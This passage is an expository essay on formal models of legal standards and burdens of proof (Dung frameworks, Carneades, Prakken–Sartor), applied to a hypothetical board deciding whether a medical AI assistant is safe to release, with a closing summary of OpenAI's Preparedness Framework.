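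Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this to *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), in which Young had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens entered the gap and caught them. They add an invented dispute about whether Young's nets were breaking, so that the fish were about to escape anyway. If nobody can inspect the nets, a court might presume that a professional fisherman maintains his equipment, and might discount Hitchens's word because he has an interest in the outcome. Someone could still believe Hitchens despite his bias, so the preference for Young's account is arguable, not justified. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider an arguable preference enough for a civil case but perhaps not for a criminal one.

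This fills the gap that the bare framework left. They tentatively match an arguable ranking with dialectical validity, but "preponderance" would be a better match, because dialectical validity requires every opposing argument to fail, and a reasonable case for Hitchens survives here.

Prakken and Sartor also change the conditions for an attack to succeed, then apply Dung's definitions to the successful attacks. They report that their model captures the standards of the Carneades system, some of which compare numerical weights. The balance of probabilities is therefore missing only from frameworks that treat all attacks alike, and a richer model can include it and still use Dung's extensions.

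### Arguments that nobody has attacked

In the five-argument example, E meets the highest standard only because nothing attacks it. Like the Carneades system, a Dung framework treats an argument that has survived serious objections the same as one that nobody has challenged. When Atkinson and Bench-Capon added F, the probability of E fell from 1 to 0.5, although the support for E had not changed.

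The same thing happens with S. The argument c1 supports the opposite conclusion from a1 and a2, so it attacks both and both attack it. The preferred extensions are {a1, a2} and {c1}, and the grounded extension is empty. On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's match, S and its denial each reach only a scintilla, and ten more arguments for S would not change this as long as c1 conflicted with them all. S would rise to beyond doubt if the board undercut c1, and would have been there from the start if the board member had never thought of c1. The exceptions e1 and e2 make no difference, because nobody has yet shown that either holds.

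Farley and Freeman's standards partly avoid this problem. An unopposed weak argument meets no standard above preponderance, since the higher standards require a better kind of argument. But an unopposed argument from a default warrant still counts as proof beyond reasonable doubt. In their 1993 model, a claim is dialectically valid only when no available move could change its status, so both sides must exhaust their possible objections, but they can draw only on the data and warrants that someone has already supplied. If nobody recorded how the developer chose M's test conversations, even an exhaustive search of the records would not establish e1.

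If the opposing party in a court case raises no objection to an argument, there may be none worth raising, because that party has lawyers and a strong motive to find one. A review board can draw the same conclusion only if someone competent has looked for objections, which is why safety engineers search deliberately for defeaters.

*Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) drops the rule that a person must accept every argument she can defend, including every unattacked one. In the paper's example, Alex says that a violin is a Stradivarius, which implies that it is expensive. A listener suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins, but she has no counter-argument. The usual rule would require her to accept what he says, whereas this model allows her to reject his argument unless further support removes her doubt. If she accepts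 that the violin is a Stradivarius, she must also accept the argument that it is expensive, because she has accepted its premise.

A board member who suspects that e1 holds could therefore decline to rely on a1, even without evidence that it does. This prevents S from winning by default. But because Müller and colleagues allow arguments to be rejected on doubt alone, a stubborn reviewer could also reject a thoroughly tested claim by doubting the premises of every argument for it.

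## Standards set by weights and thresholds

The Carneades system lets a reviewer who doubts an argument but cannot refute it give it less weight instead of rejecting it outright. Its audience assigns each argument a numerical weight, and most of its standards depend on how these weights compare with each other and with fixed thresholds. Gordon and the philosopher Douglas Walton published the definitions in 2009. Van Gijzel and Prakken (2012) restated them and corrected several small mistakes in *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*.

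### Arguments, exceptions and audiences

An argument in the system consists of premises, exceptions and a conclusion. For the medical assistant M, argument a1 has the clean test conversations as its premise, e1 (that the test conversations are unlike real ones) as its exception and S as its conclusion. An argument against a statement, such as c1, is also an argument for the statement's negation.

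The audience supplies a consistent set of assumptions, which are statements it takes as given, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each argument. Each statement also has its own standard of proof, and it is acceptable if the arguments for and against it satisfy that standard. Only applicable arguments count. An argument is applicable if it passes two tests:

- Premises: the audience assumes each premise or, if it has assumed neither the premise nor its negation, the premise is acceptable.
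- Exceptions: the audience assumes none of the exceptions, and none is acceptable unless the audience assumes its negation.

An argument therefore remains applicable if nobody has established an exception to it, so a1 and a2 both count for now. The definitions refer to each other, because whether an argument applies can depend on whether another statement is acceptable. Evaluating a case starts from the audience's assumptions and works towards the main claim. The 2009 version rules out circular chains of arguments so that this process always ends.

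Each statement has its own standard, so a board can require clear and convincing evidence for S but only a preponderance for e1. A critic could then defeat a1 with a fairly modest case that the test conversations are unrealistic.

Acceptance is all or nothing, as it was for Cohen. A premise that barely meets its standard supports a conclusion as fully as one that the audience takes for granted, while a premise that barely misses its standard gives no support. Van Gijzel and Prakken give an abstract example of the second effect, illustrated here with a road accident. Two equally credible witnesses disagree about whether a driver was drunk. His being drunk would be a reason to think that he caused the crash, and ice on the road is an equally weighty reason to think that he did not. Every argument has a weight of 0.5, and every statement must meet the preponderance standard. Neither "drunk"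 nor "sober" meets it, so the argument from drunkenness does not apply, and the conclusion that he did not cause the crash is accepted because of the ice.

Some logicians find this result wrong, because nobody has shown that the driver was sober. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) defends it on the grounds that whoever relied on his drunkenness had to prove it and failed, so the audience should disregard the claim that he was drunk. This reasoning suits a trial, which has to end. It suits a safety review less well, because an unresolved dispute about e1 would leave a1 with its full weight unless the board chose to lower it.

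### The five definitions

Let *pro* be the largest weight among the applicable arguments for a claim, and *con* the largest weight among the applicable arguments against it, or 0 if there are none. The Greek letters α, β and γ stand for thresholds. The 2009 standards are:

- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim.
- Preponderance of the evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim, and *pro* > *con*.
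- Clear and convincing evidence: the claim meets the preponderance standard, *pro* > α, and *pro* − *con* > β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the claim meets the clear and convincing standard, and *con* < γ.
- Dialectical validity: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim and none against it.

α sets how strong the support must be on its own, β sets the margin by which it must outweigh the opposition, and γ limits how much opposition may remain. Most of the standards' names come from Farley and Freeman, but the conditions differ. For instance, their dialectical validity required a credible argument, whereas here any applicable argument is enough.

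Van Gijzel and Prakken work through a case with α and β both set to 0.3. One argument for a claim weighs 0.4. Three arguments against it weigh 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, but the first has a premise that nobody has established and the audience assumes an exception to the second, which leaves only the argument weighing 0.5. The claim must meet the preponderance standard and fails because 0.4 is less than 0.5. Its negation must meet the clear and convincing evidence standard and also fails, because its margin of 0.1 is below the required 0.3, so the audience can accept neither.

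### Grading the claim about M

Suppose the review board gives a1 a weight of 0.8, a2 a weight of 0.55 and c1 a weight of 0.3, and sets α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. The result depends on which arguments apply:

| Situation | *Pro* | *Con* | Standards that S meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three arguments apply | 0.8 | 0.3 | scintilla, preponderance, clear and convincing |
| The board accepts e1 | 0.55 | 0.3 | scintilla, preponderance |
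| The board accepts e1 and e2 | no argument | 0.3 | none |
| Only c1 drops out | 0.8 | 0 | all five |

At the start, the evidence for S is clear and convincing because the strongest argument for S weighs 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, and outweighs the counterargument c1 by 0.5, above the required margin of 0.3. S is not proven beyond reasonable doubt, because c1 weighs 0.3 and the limit is 0.2. It is also not dialectically valid, because c1 applies.

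If the board accepts e1, a1 no longer applies and S depends on a2, the argument from the clinicians' 200 hours. Its weight of 0.55 still exceeds the threshold of 0.5, but it outweighs c1 by only 0.25. If the board also accepts e2, nothing supports S, and c1 alone is enough for the negation of S to meet the scintilla and preponderance standards and to be dialectically valid.

In the last row, the board has accepted an exception to c1, for instance that someone had switched off the earlier model's filter. S then meets every standard, although the evidence for it has not changed. As in the Dung framework, more evidence for S could not have achieved this, because c1 would still weigh 0.3 however much a1 weighed. For S to meet the beyond-reasonable-doubt standard, the developer has to answer c1 or persuade the board to give it less weight.

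### Why the standards do not form one ladder

Four of the standards, starting with scintilla, increase in strictness, so a claim that meets one also meets those below it. Dialectical validity is not part of this order. A dialectically valid claim also meets the preponderance standard if its supporting argument has some weight, since there is no opposing argument to outweigh. But it may not meet the clear and convincing standard. For example, when the board has accepted both e1 and e2, the negation of S is dialectically valid, but its only supporting argument has a weight of 0.3, below the threshold α of 0.5.

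A claim can also be beyond reasonable doubt without being dialectically valid. If the board had given c1 a weight of 0.15, S would have been beyond reasonable doubt, because 0.8 exceeds 0.5, the margin is 0.65, and 0.15 is below 0.2. But c1 would still have applied, so S would not have been dialectically valid. The standards therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs have neither standard stronger than the other.

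The two standards therefore protect against different mistakes. Dialectical validity prevents an audience from accepting a claim while any objection stands, however slight, but a weak argument can succeed if nobody has looked for objections. The definition of beyond reasonable doubt excludes weak arguments, but it lets an audience outweigh an objection without answering it. A safety board may reasonably want both standards, because c1 is a report of dangerous answers in use, and giving it a low weight does not explain why those answers occurred.

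### The versions of 2006 and 2007

In the earlier versions, the standards were ranked on a single scale of strength. In *The Carneades Argumentation Framework* (2006), Gordon and Walton defined four standards and held that a statement meeting one also meets all the weaker ones. Scintilla, preponderance and dialectical validity were much as in the 2009 version. But a claim was beyond reasonable doubt only if at least one argument supported it, every argument for it was applicable, and no argument against it was applicable.

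Under the 2006 definition, offering a bad argument alongside a good one hurts a party's case. Suppose c1 has dropped out and the board has accepted e2 but not e1. Then a1 stands unopposed, but S is not beyond reasonable doubt because a2 has failed. The developer would have done better not to mention the clinicians. Under the 2009 definition, the failure of a2 makes no difference.

In 2006, only the preponderance standard used weights, which were whole numbers from 0 to 10 that the audience assigned to premises. An argument had the same weight as its lowest-weighted premise, so one with premises weighing 9 and 4 had a weight of 4. Gordon and Walton had considered using real numbers between 0 and 1, as in probability theory, but doubted that people could estimate weights that precisely.

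The 2007 version, by Gordon, Prakken and Walton, had no numbers. The audience could rank one argument above another or leave the two unranked. The three standards, from weakest to strongest, were scintilla, best argument and dialectical validity. Best argument required an applicable argument for the claim to rank above every applicable argument against it. Gordon and colleagues did not claim that any of these standards adequately modelled a legal one, and they left the standard of beyond reasonable doubt to future research. They mentioned Prakken and Sartor's suggestion that one argument should rank above another only if it is much stronger. The threshold β in the 2009 version expresses that idea, but it needs numbers because a ranking does not show how much stronger one argument is than another.

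Both early versions also had a third type of premise, which holds until someone questions it. In 2009 Gordon and Walton kept only ordinary premises and exceptions. The types matter mainly for deciding which party has to produce evidence.

### Combining several arguments

The standards use the largest weight on each side, not the sum, so a2 adds nothing to the support for S as long as a1 applies. The board would reach the same result without the clinicians' 200 hours of work. This seems wasteful, since two different tests that agree usually give more support than one.

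In *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, Gordon and Walton reject adding the weights of arguments because arguments are rarely independent. If the same people had designed M's test conversations and briefed the clinicians, one mistaken idea of what patients ask could have spoiled both tests, and adding the weights would count the same evidence twice. Adding 0.8 and 0.55 also gives 1.35, which is above the scale's maximum.

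Two reasons can be weaker together than either is alone. Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* gives the standard example. Heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain. But rain cools a runner down, so someone who would stay at home in heat alone or rain alone may be willing to run in both. Some people find the combination pleasant enough to be a reason to go.

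Prakken proposed three principles for combining arguments:

1. A combination of arguments can be weaker than the arguments taken separately, as well as stronger.
2. Once someone has combined several arguments, the individual arguments no longer have any effect of their own.
3. A flawed argument may not be part of a combination.

Prakken also describes two witnesses who make the same statement. Gordon and Walton give each testimony a weight of 0.5. Normally the witnesses' agreement would justify a combined weight above 0.5. But if they belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false, their agreement counts against the statement, and the combined weight should be below 0.5.

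To represent this in the system, someone replaces the two arguments with a single argument that has both testimonies as premises, and the audience gives it a weight. Gordon and Walton say that their model satisfies all three principles. It can, but only if users make this replacement themselves, because nothing in the definitions removes the separate arguments. If those arguments stayed, the largest weight for the statement would still be 0.5, and the lower weight of the combination would have no effect.

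Flawed arguments cause a further difficulty. Suppose the board combined a1 and a2 into one argument weighing 0.9, with both e1 and e2 as exceptions. If it then accepted e1, the whole argument would fail, and the board would lose the clinicians' evidence along with the test conversations unless it brought back a2 on its own. To be ready for every possibility, the board would need a separately weighted argument for every combination of its evidence, which means three arguments for two pieces of evidence and 1,023 for ten.

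Using the largest weight has the same drawback for objections. Ten independent objections, each weighing 0.15, would leave S beyond reasonable doubt, because none of them reaches the limit of 0.2. Yet a board with ten independent objections has more reason to hesitate than a board with one. Gordon and Walton noted in 2006 that a standard could compare sums instead, which would take all ten objections into account but would count related objections more than once.

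In *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, Selinger and Koszowy (2016) identify one part of the system that needs more work as its use of proof standards to evaluate several separate arguments for one conclusion. The system's designers have since changed this part. Walton and Gordon (2017) discuss cumulative arguments, in which each premise alone gives some support and each further premise strengthens the conclusion. According to Gordon (2018), a later model can represent such arguments without the explosion in their number. This partly answers the complaint that the older system could not represent how the man's confidence grows in the rope example.

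### Where the numbers come from

The audience assigns the weights. Gordon and colleagues wrote in 2007 that judging the relative strength of the evidence in a criminal trial is the jury's task. The thresholds come from the rules of the proceeding, and Gordon and Walton deliberately assign them no values. They also decline to treat the standards as probabilities, partly because the statistics needed to calculate probabilities are usually missing when people argue about facts.

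This division of labour lets two board members who disagree about S find out whether they disagree about the weight of c1, whether e1 holds, or how much doubt is tolerable. Gordon and Walton wanted people without training in logic to be able to follow such an explanation, and anyone interested to be able to check whether a decision was justified, given the arguments and the standards.

The drawback is that the definitions provide no way to check whether a weight is right. A board may treat S as beyond reasonable doubt if it gives c1 a weight of 0.19 but not if it gives it 0.3, and it cannot use the definitions to tell which weight correctly reflects the earlier model's failures. A board that chooses its thresholds after seeing the weights can often get whatever result it likes. The board should therefore fix α, β and γ before anyone presents an argument, just as a court knows which standard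 applies before it hears the witnesses.

It should also check how much each weight matters. With all three arguments included, the evidence for S is clear and convincing as long as a1 weighs more than 0.6, so lowering that weight from 0.8 to 0.7 would not change the result. Once e1 has removed a1, S fails by a small amount, and a weight of 0.61 for a2 instead of 0.55 would reverse the result. Few people could defend a difference of 0.06 between two such judgements.

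Subtracting one weight from another also assumes more than ranking them does. In 2006 Gordon and Walton described their scale as ordinal, meaning that its numbers show only order. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so it should not affect any result on such a scale, but it does affect the clear and convincing standard. After the board accepts e1, squaring gives 0.3025 for a2, 0.09 for c1, 0.25 for α and 0.09 for β. The margin between a2 and c1 is then 0.2125, which exceeds β, so S passes where it failed before. The standard therefore makes sense only if a step from 0.3 to 0.4 represents the same gain in strength as a step from 0.7 to 0.8. Nobody has explained how an audience could tell whether it does.

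The values of the thresholds also determine whether a standard is as demanding as its name suggests. In van Gijzel and Prakken's worked example, γ is 0.6, though the example does not require either statement to be beyond reasonable doubt. With these thresholds, a claim with a weight of 0.9 in its favour and 0.55 against it would meet that standard, which no criminal court would accept. The numbers are only illustrative, but the formal definition permits them. The definition therefore captures how the legal standards relate to each other, but not how demanding each one is.

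In *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, Gordon and Walton later made an argument's weight depend partly on its form rather than only on the audience. They attach weighing functions to argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning such as the appeal to an expert's opinion. Similar arguments would get their weights by the same rule. Someone still has to choose the rule, but people can examine it before they know which side it will favour.

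### The translation into Dung's frameworks

Van Gijzel and Prakken proved that Dung's frameworks can represent every standard in the Carneades system, including the balance of probabilities, which the frameworks lack on their own. They did this by translating Carneades into ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules, works out which arguments defeat which, and produces a Dung framework.

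They divide each Carneades argument into two steps. The premises support the intermediate statement that the argument is applicable, and this statement supports the conclusion. An established exception undercuts the step to applicability. The standard of proof determines which opposing arguments, if they are applicable, undercut the step to the conclusion:

- Scintilla of evidence: none of them do.
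- Preponderance of the evidence: those that weigh at least as much as the argument itself.
- Clear and convincing evidence: those whose weight plus β is at least the argument's weight. The step also fails if the argument's own weight does not exceed α.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the same as for clear and convincing evidence, along with any that weigh γ or more.
- Dialectical validity: all of them.

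Under the clear and convincing standard, an opposing argument needs a weight of at least 0.5 to defeat a1, so c1 has no effect and S is acceptable. Under the beyond reasonable doubt standard, a weight of 0.2 is enough, so c1 defeats both a1 and a2.

In the bare Dung framework, a1 and c1 attacked each other. In the translation, the weights and the standard determine in advance whether c1 defeats a1, and the attacks never form a cycle. Dung had proved that a framework of this kind has exactly one extension, which is both grounded and preferred. Van Gijzel and Prakken proved that this extension contains an argument for a statement exactly when the audience assumes the statement or it is acceptable in Carneades.

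This refuted two claims. Gordon and colleagues had claimed in 2007 that Dung's frameworks could not faithfully model the system, and Brewka and Gordon had claimed in 2010 that any such model would need circular attacks. The translation also let the system handle circular arguments, which the 2009 version had excluded. Van Gijzel and Prakken take an example from Brewka and Gordon in which a family can afford a holiday in Greece or Italy but not both. Each country has an argument in its favor, with going to the other country as the exception. The translation produces two preferred extensions, one for each country, and a grounded extension that contains neither.

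The translation also preserved a flaw. If a statement and its negation each need only a scintilla of evidence, both can be acceptable, as S and its negation would be at the start of the board's review. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an audience that drew all the consequences would have to accept every statement. Van Gijzel and Prakken suggest disallowing standards that can make contradictory statements acceptable together. Alternatively, contradictory conclusions could attack each other, but then the translation would no longer match the original system exactly. A simpler precaution is to use scintilla only to decide whether a point deserves consideration, which is its usual role in law.

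Gordon still held in 2018 that weighing pros and cons "cannot be simply and intuitively reduced to attacks". His view is compatible with the proof because, in the translation, the weighing happens when someone works out which arguments attack which, and the finished framework records only the outcome. A reader can see from the framework that c1 defeats a1 under one standard and not another, but has to go back to the weights to find out why.

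## Who has to meet the standard, and what happens when the evidence is balanced

If the arguments for and against a claim weigh the same, neither the claim nor its negation meets the preponderance standard. A court still has to decide, so it rules against the party with the burden of proof, which is the one that had to meet the standard. Under a higher standard, that party can lose even with much better evidence than its opponent.

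### The kinds of burden

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish several duties that lawyers often call by the same name. Roughly in the order in which they arise, the main ones are:

- Burden of claiming: a party must assert a point in its favour, usually at the first opportunity, or the court will disregard it.
- Burden of questioning, which Prakken and Sartor call the burden of contesting: once one party has asserted a fact, the other must dispute it or the court will take it as true. In Dutch and Italian civil cases, this holds even if nobody has offered evidence for the fact.
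- Burden of production: a party must bring forward enough evidence for the point to be considered. In a jury trial, the judge checks this before the jury deliberates, and decides the point against the party if there is too little.
- Burden of persuasion: a party must meet the standard of proof. The jury, or a judge sitting without one, checks this only at the end, when all the evidence is in.
- Tactical burden: a party that would probably lose if the proceeding ended now has a practical reason to bring more evidence. This can happen at any stage.

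The law assigns the first four, whereas the tactical burden depends on the state of the evidence. The burden of production has a low standard, which some lawyers describe as a scintilla of evidence and others as enough evidence for reasonable people to disagree. Once met, this burden plays no further part. The burden of persuasion stays with the same party throughout, but the tactical burden can pass back and forth any number of times.

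Prakken and Sartor illustrate this with a murder trial. The prosecution proves that the accused killed the victim and meant to, so she will probably be convicted unless she responds. She calls a witness who says that the victim threatened her with a knife. If the judge finds this evidence so weak that reasonable people could not disagree about it, she loses the point immediately. Otherwise the jury must consider self-defence, and the prosecution now risks losing. It calls a witness who says that she had time to run away. She replies that this witness is a friend of the victim, which undercuts his testimony. The tactical burden shifts to the other side after each move, but the prosecution has the burden of persuasion throughout.

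The accused had to produce evidence of self-defence, but she never had to persuade anyone of it, because in criminal cases the prosecution must prove that no such exception applies. In civil cases, a defendant who claims an exception must usually both produce evidence of it and persuade the court. For example, a plaintiff may prove that the defendant accepted his offer, and she may reply that she was insane at the time. If the evidence about her insanity is balanced, the contract stands.

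This applies to exceptions that the law itself recognises. Suppose instead that two witnesses say the defendant accepted the offer, and she attacks their credibility. The plaintiff is relying on the generalisation that two witnesses who agree usually tell the truth. The defendant only has to raise enough doubt about it, because the plaintiff still has the burden of persuading the court that she accepted.

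In the review of the medical assistant M, e1 is an exception of this sort. The argument a1 relies on the generalisation that systems behave in use much as they do in tests, and e1 (that the test conversations are unlike real ones) is a reason not to apply it here. If the developer has to persuade the board of S, a board member who raises e1 doesn't have to prove it, but she does have to create enough doubt that a1 no longer supports S to the required standard. The board can still impose a burden of production to keep out frivolous objections. For instance, it might ask her for a few real patients' questions on subjects the tests left out before the developer has to answer.

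### Standards without burdens in the Carneades system

In the Carneades system, each statement has its own standard of proof, and so does its negation. In law, a court first decides which side has the burden and then applies the standard only to what that side has to prove. Prakken and Sartor argue in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* that the system therefore misrepresents legal burdens.

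Under Gordon and Walton's definition, a party has met the burden of persuasion for a statement if the statement is acceptable at the end of the dispute. So if self-defence is acceptable at the end of a murder trial, the accused has met a burden of persuasion for it, even though he never had that burden.

A user of the system must also rewrite the prosecution's argument partway through the trial. At the start, self-defence is an exception to the argument that the accused committed the crime and should be punished, because he has to produce evidence for it. Suppose he does, the prosecution replies, and neither self-defence nor its negation meets the required standard. The exception is not established, so unless the user rewrites the argument for punishment, it still applies and he is convicted despite a reasonable doubt.

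To prevent this, the user can delete the exception and add "there was no self-defence" to the argument as an ordinary premise. The prosecution then has to establish that premise, so the same doubt leads to acquittal. Gordon and Walton noted the need for this change themselves. Prakken and Sartor object that the prosecution can now succeed only by giving a positive argument that there was no self-defence, whereas a real prosecutor could also succeed by discrediting the accused's evidence.

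The review board faces the same choice about a1. If it treats e1 as an exception, it keeps a1 when the dispute about the test conversations is balanced. It must drop a1 in the same situation if it makes "the test conversations are like real ones" a premise. Using a premise suits a board that expects the developer to prove S, but the system doesn't require that choice.

### Default and inverted burdens

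In Prakken and Sartor's own model, the party making the main claim normally has the burden of persuasion for that claim and for whatever it offers in support. They call this a default burden. If the party fails to meet it, the claim is unproven, but nobody has to accept the opposite.

The law sometimes requires the other side to prove a point in its own defence. Prakken and Sartor call this an inverted burden and say it occurs in civil cases but never in criminal ones. If the other side fails to prove the point, the court must treat the opposite as established, even when the evidence is balanced.

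They build the difference into the conditions under which one argument defeats another. Let β be the margin that the standard demands, as in the Carneades system. When two arguments have opposite conclusions, each may or may not defeat the other:

- An argument whose conclusion has a default burden defeats its rival if it weighs at least as much.
- An argument whose conclusion has an inverted burden defeats its rival only if it weighs more than the rival plus β.
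- An argument whose conclusion has no burden defeats its rival unless the rival outweighs it by more than β.

Their definition joins these conditions with "or else", but their worked examples give the right results only if each condition applies to its own kind of burden.

An argument strictly defeats its rival if it defeats the rival and the rival does not defeat it. A party with a default burden can therefore remove the opposing argument only if its own argument is stronger by more than the margin β. Any advantage is enough under the preponderance standard, where β is 0, but proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a large one.

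The resulting defeats form a Dung framework, which gives each argument one of three statuses. An argument is justified if it belongs to every extension, overruled if a justified argument defeats it, and defensible otherwise. Someone with a burden of persuasion must end up with a justified argument, not just a defensible one.

Prakken and Sartor use the numbers only as shorthand for judgements such as "much stronger". This partly answers the worry about subtracting one weight from another, because a jury can judge whether one argument is strong enough to remove the doubt raised by another without measuring both on a scale. But the model doesn't help the jury make that judgement.

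### Self-defence

In the criminal example, the prosecution has a default burden for the claim that there was no self-defence. Prakken and Sartor require its argument to weigh more than 0.9, and set β at 0.8. The two figures agree because the opposing weights add up to 1 in each of their cases, so an argument above 0.9 faces one below 0.1. The table gives their three cases:

| Weight for self-defence | Weight against it | Which argument defeats which | Outcome |
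|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | only the prosecution's defeats its rival | punishment is justified |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | each defeats the other | punishment is only defensible |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | only the accused's defeats its rival | punishment is overruled |

In the first case, the prosecution's argument outweighs the accused's and so defeats it. The accused's argument has no burden, so the model adds the margin to its weight before comparing the two. The total, 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85, is still less than the prosecution's 0.95, so his argument does not defeat the prosecution's. The conclusion that he did not act in self-defence is therefore justified.

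In the second case, the prosecution's argument again defeats the accused's, but adding the margin to his gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, more than the prosecution's 0.7. Each argument therefore defeats the other, so self-defence, its absence and punishment are all defensible. Prakken and Sartor mistakenly write "justified" in their worked calculation, but they give the correct status in their informal discussion of the same case. The accused goes free even though the argument against him weighs more than twice as much as his.

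In the third case, the prosecution's argument weighs less than its rival and cannot defeat it, so self-defence is justified. The accused is acquitted in both the second and third cases, but self-defence is established only in the third.

### Medical negligence

The civil example concerns a patient injured in an operation for appendicitis. The patient argues that such operations are not normally risky, so the injury is a sign of negligence. The doctor points to a good past record. Under Italian law, as Prakken and Sartor describe it, the doctor has to prove that there was no negligence, which is an inverted burden. The standard is preponderance, so β is 0. The table compares this rule with one that gives the patient a default burden for negligence:

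| Weight for negligence | Weight against it | Doctor has the inverted burden | Patient has the default burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no compensation | no compensation |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | compensation | compensation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | compensation | claim unproven |

The rules differ only when the weights are equal, as they are here at 0.5. An argument with an inverted burden must outweigh its rival, so the doctor's argument fails to defeat the patient's. The patient's argument has no burden and defeats the doctor's because its weight is not lower. Negligence is therefore justified, and the doctor must pay. If the patient had the default burden instead, each argument would defeat the other and everything would be defensible, so the patient would fail to prove the claim.

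An inverted burden also covers the evidence behind the doctor's defence. Suppose the doctor replies that this operation was risky because tests showed the patient had bad circulation, and the patient produces other tests that showed nothing wrong. The doctor has to prove both the risk and the bad circulation. If the two sets of tests are equally strong, the court must treat the patient's circulation as normal, and this explanation of the injury fails. Prakken and Sartor describe how burdens spread in this way but leave the exact rules to future work.

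### Burdens as a second stage of evaluation

In the model above, the weights on the two sides determine whether a party has met its burden. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, add that every step supporting the party's argument must also be secure. If the prosecution's case against self-defence depends on a witness, and the evidence about the witness's reliability is balanced, the prosecution has not met its burden, even if the testimony directly contradicts the accused.

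The first stage of their model ignores burdens and marks each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, using the grounded extension. The second stage revisits the undecided arguments. It rejects an argument that has the burden of persuasion if the argument does not outrank every rival that has not been rejected, or if any step the argument directly relies on remains doubtful. It generally accepts the opposing argument, unless it has rejected one of that argument's own steps.

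In their criminal example, a woman has shot and killed a robber in her house. The prosecution has proved that she killed him intentionally. The defence says the robber was threatening her with a gun, and the prosecution says he was running away. The evidence on this point is balanced, so self-defence and murder are both undecided after the first stage. The prosecution has the burden of showing there was no self-defence, so its argument is rejected in the second stage of the model. Self-defence is accepted and the woman is acquitted.

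In their version of the malpractice case, it is uncertain whether the doctor followed medical guidelines. The patient has the burden of proving that the doctor is liable, but the doctor has the burden of proving that she was not negligent. The model evaluates negligence first. The doctor fails to meet her burden, so the model accepts that she was negligent, and her argument against liability fails along with her defence.

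This result is odd because the model accepts that the doctor was negligent but leaves undecided whether she followed the guidelines. Calegari and Sartor let users stop there or add a stage that also accepts that she did not follow them. Stopping seems better, because the burden determines who loses when the evidence is balanced and is not evidence about what the doctor did.

The same consideration is also a reason not to accept self-defence in the shooting case. Prakken and Sartor's earlier model would leave it defensible, which is enough for an acquittal. Accepting it goes further than the evidence supports, and could matter if the robber's family later sued the woman and a court treated the point as settled. Calegari and Sartor's model therefore partly loses the distinction between failing to prove a claim and having to accept its opposite. It also ranks arguments without measuring how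 far one outranks another, so it cannot yet distinguish preponderance from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Calegari and Sartor leave standards of proof to later work.

### Two rules for releasing an AI system

A review board can release a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or restrict it unless someone shows that it is safe. The first rule puts the burden of persuasion on the system's critics, and the second puts it on the developer. The board can examine the same evidence and apply the same standard under either rule.

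For M, suppose the standard is clear and convincing evidence, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 as before. When all the arguments apply, S meets this standard, so the board accepts it under both rules. The rules give different results once the board has accepted e1, which leaves a2, the argument from the clinicians' 200 hours, with a weight of 0.55 against 0.3 for c1, the argument from the earlier model's failures. Prakken and Sartor's conditions then give:

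| Burden | Result | What the board may do |
|---|---|---|
| The critics have a default burden for "S is false" | S is justified | rely on S |
| The developer has a default burden for S | S is defensible | neither rely on S nor treat it as false |
| The developer has an inverted burden for S | "S is false" is justified | treat M as failing the safety limit |

With a default burden on the developer, a2 defeats c1 because it is heavier. But c1 also defeats a2, because 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is more than 0.55. Release fails because nobody has proved S. With an inverted burden, a2 would need to weigh more than 0.6 to defeat c1, so it defeats nothing, while c1 still defeats a2. The board would then have to accept the conclusion with weaker support. In the malpractice case, an inverted burden decided only exact ties, but combined with a demanding margin it can reverse a clear advantage. A default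 burden is enough for a board that only wants to withhold M until the developer proves S.

If the board accepts e2 as well, only c1 remains, and it is too weak to be clear and convincing evidence that S is false. If the critics have the burden, the board must then release M even though no argument for its safety remains. A rule of "release unless danger is shown" therefore needs a low standard of proof for danger to protect people from a system that nobody has tested properly.

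One reason to give developers the burden is how serious a wrongful release could be, which was Rudner's point about the drug. Another is access to evidence. Prakken and Sartor note that the law bases some presumptions on fairness, for example because one party has better access to the information. M's developer knows how it chose the 30,000 test conversations and can run more, while a critic may have only public reports about an earlier model. The opposing worry, from *Addington*, is that nobody can meet too high a standard. If M is safe and useful, patients go without its benefits while the board withholds it.

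### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Critical capability in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

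The framework separates the claim that a model has reached a capability level from the claim that its safeguards are good enough. To assess capability, staff run automated tests and compare the results with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group may ask for more research, and may conclude that the model is below the threshold if the scores are low. The framework does not assign a burden of persuasion for this judgement or specify how sure the group must be.

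The burden is clearer for safeguards. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The group can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards achieve this, so whoever wants to release the model has to support that claim. "Reasonable evidence" that a safeguard is failing is enough to prompt a review, but OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards before relaxing its own. The different wording suggests graded standards, though OpenAI does not define these phrases.

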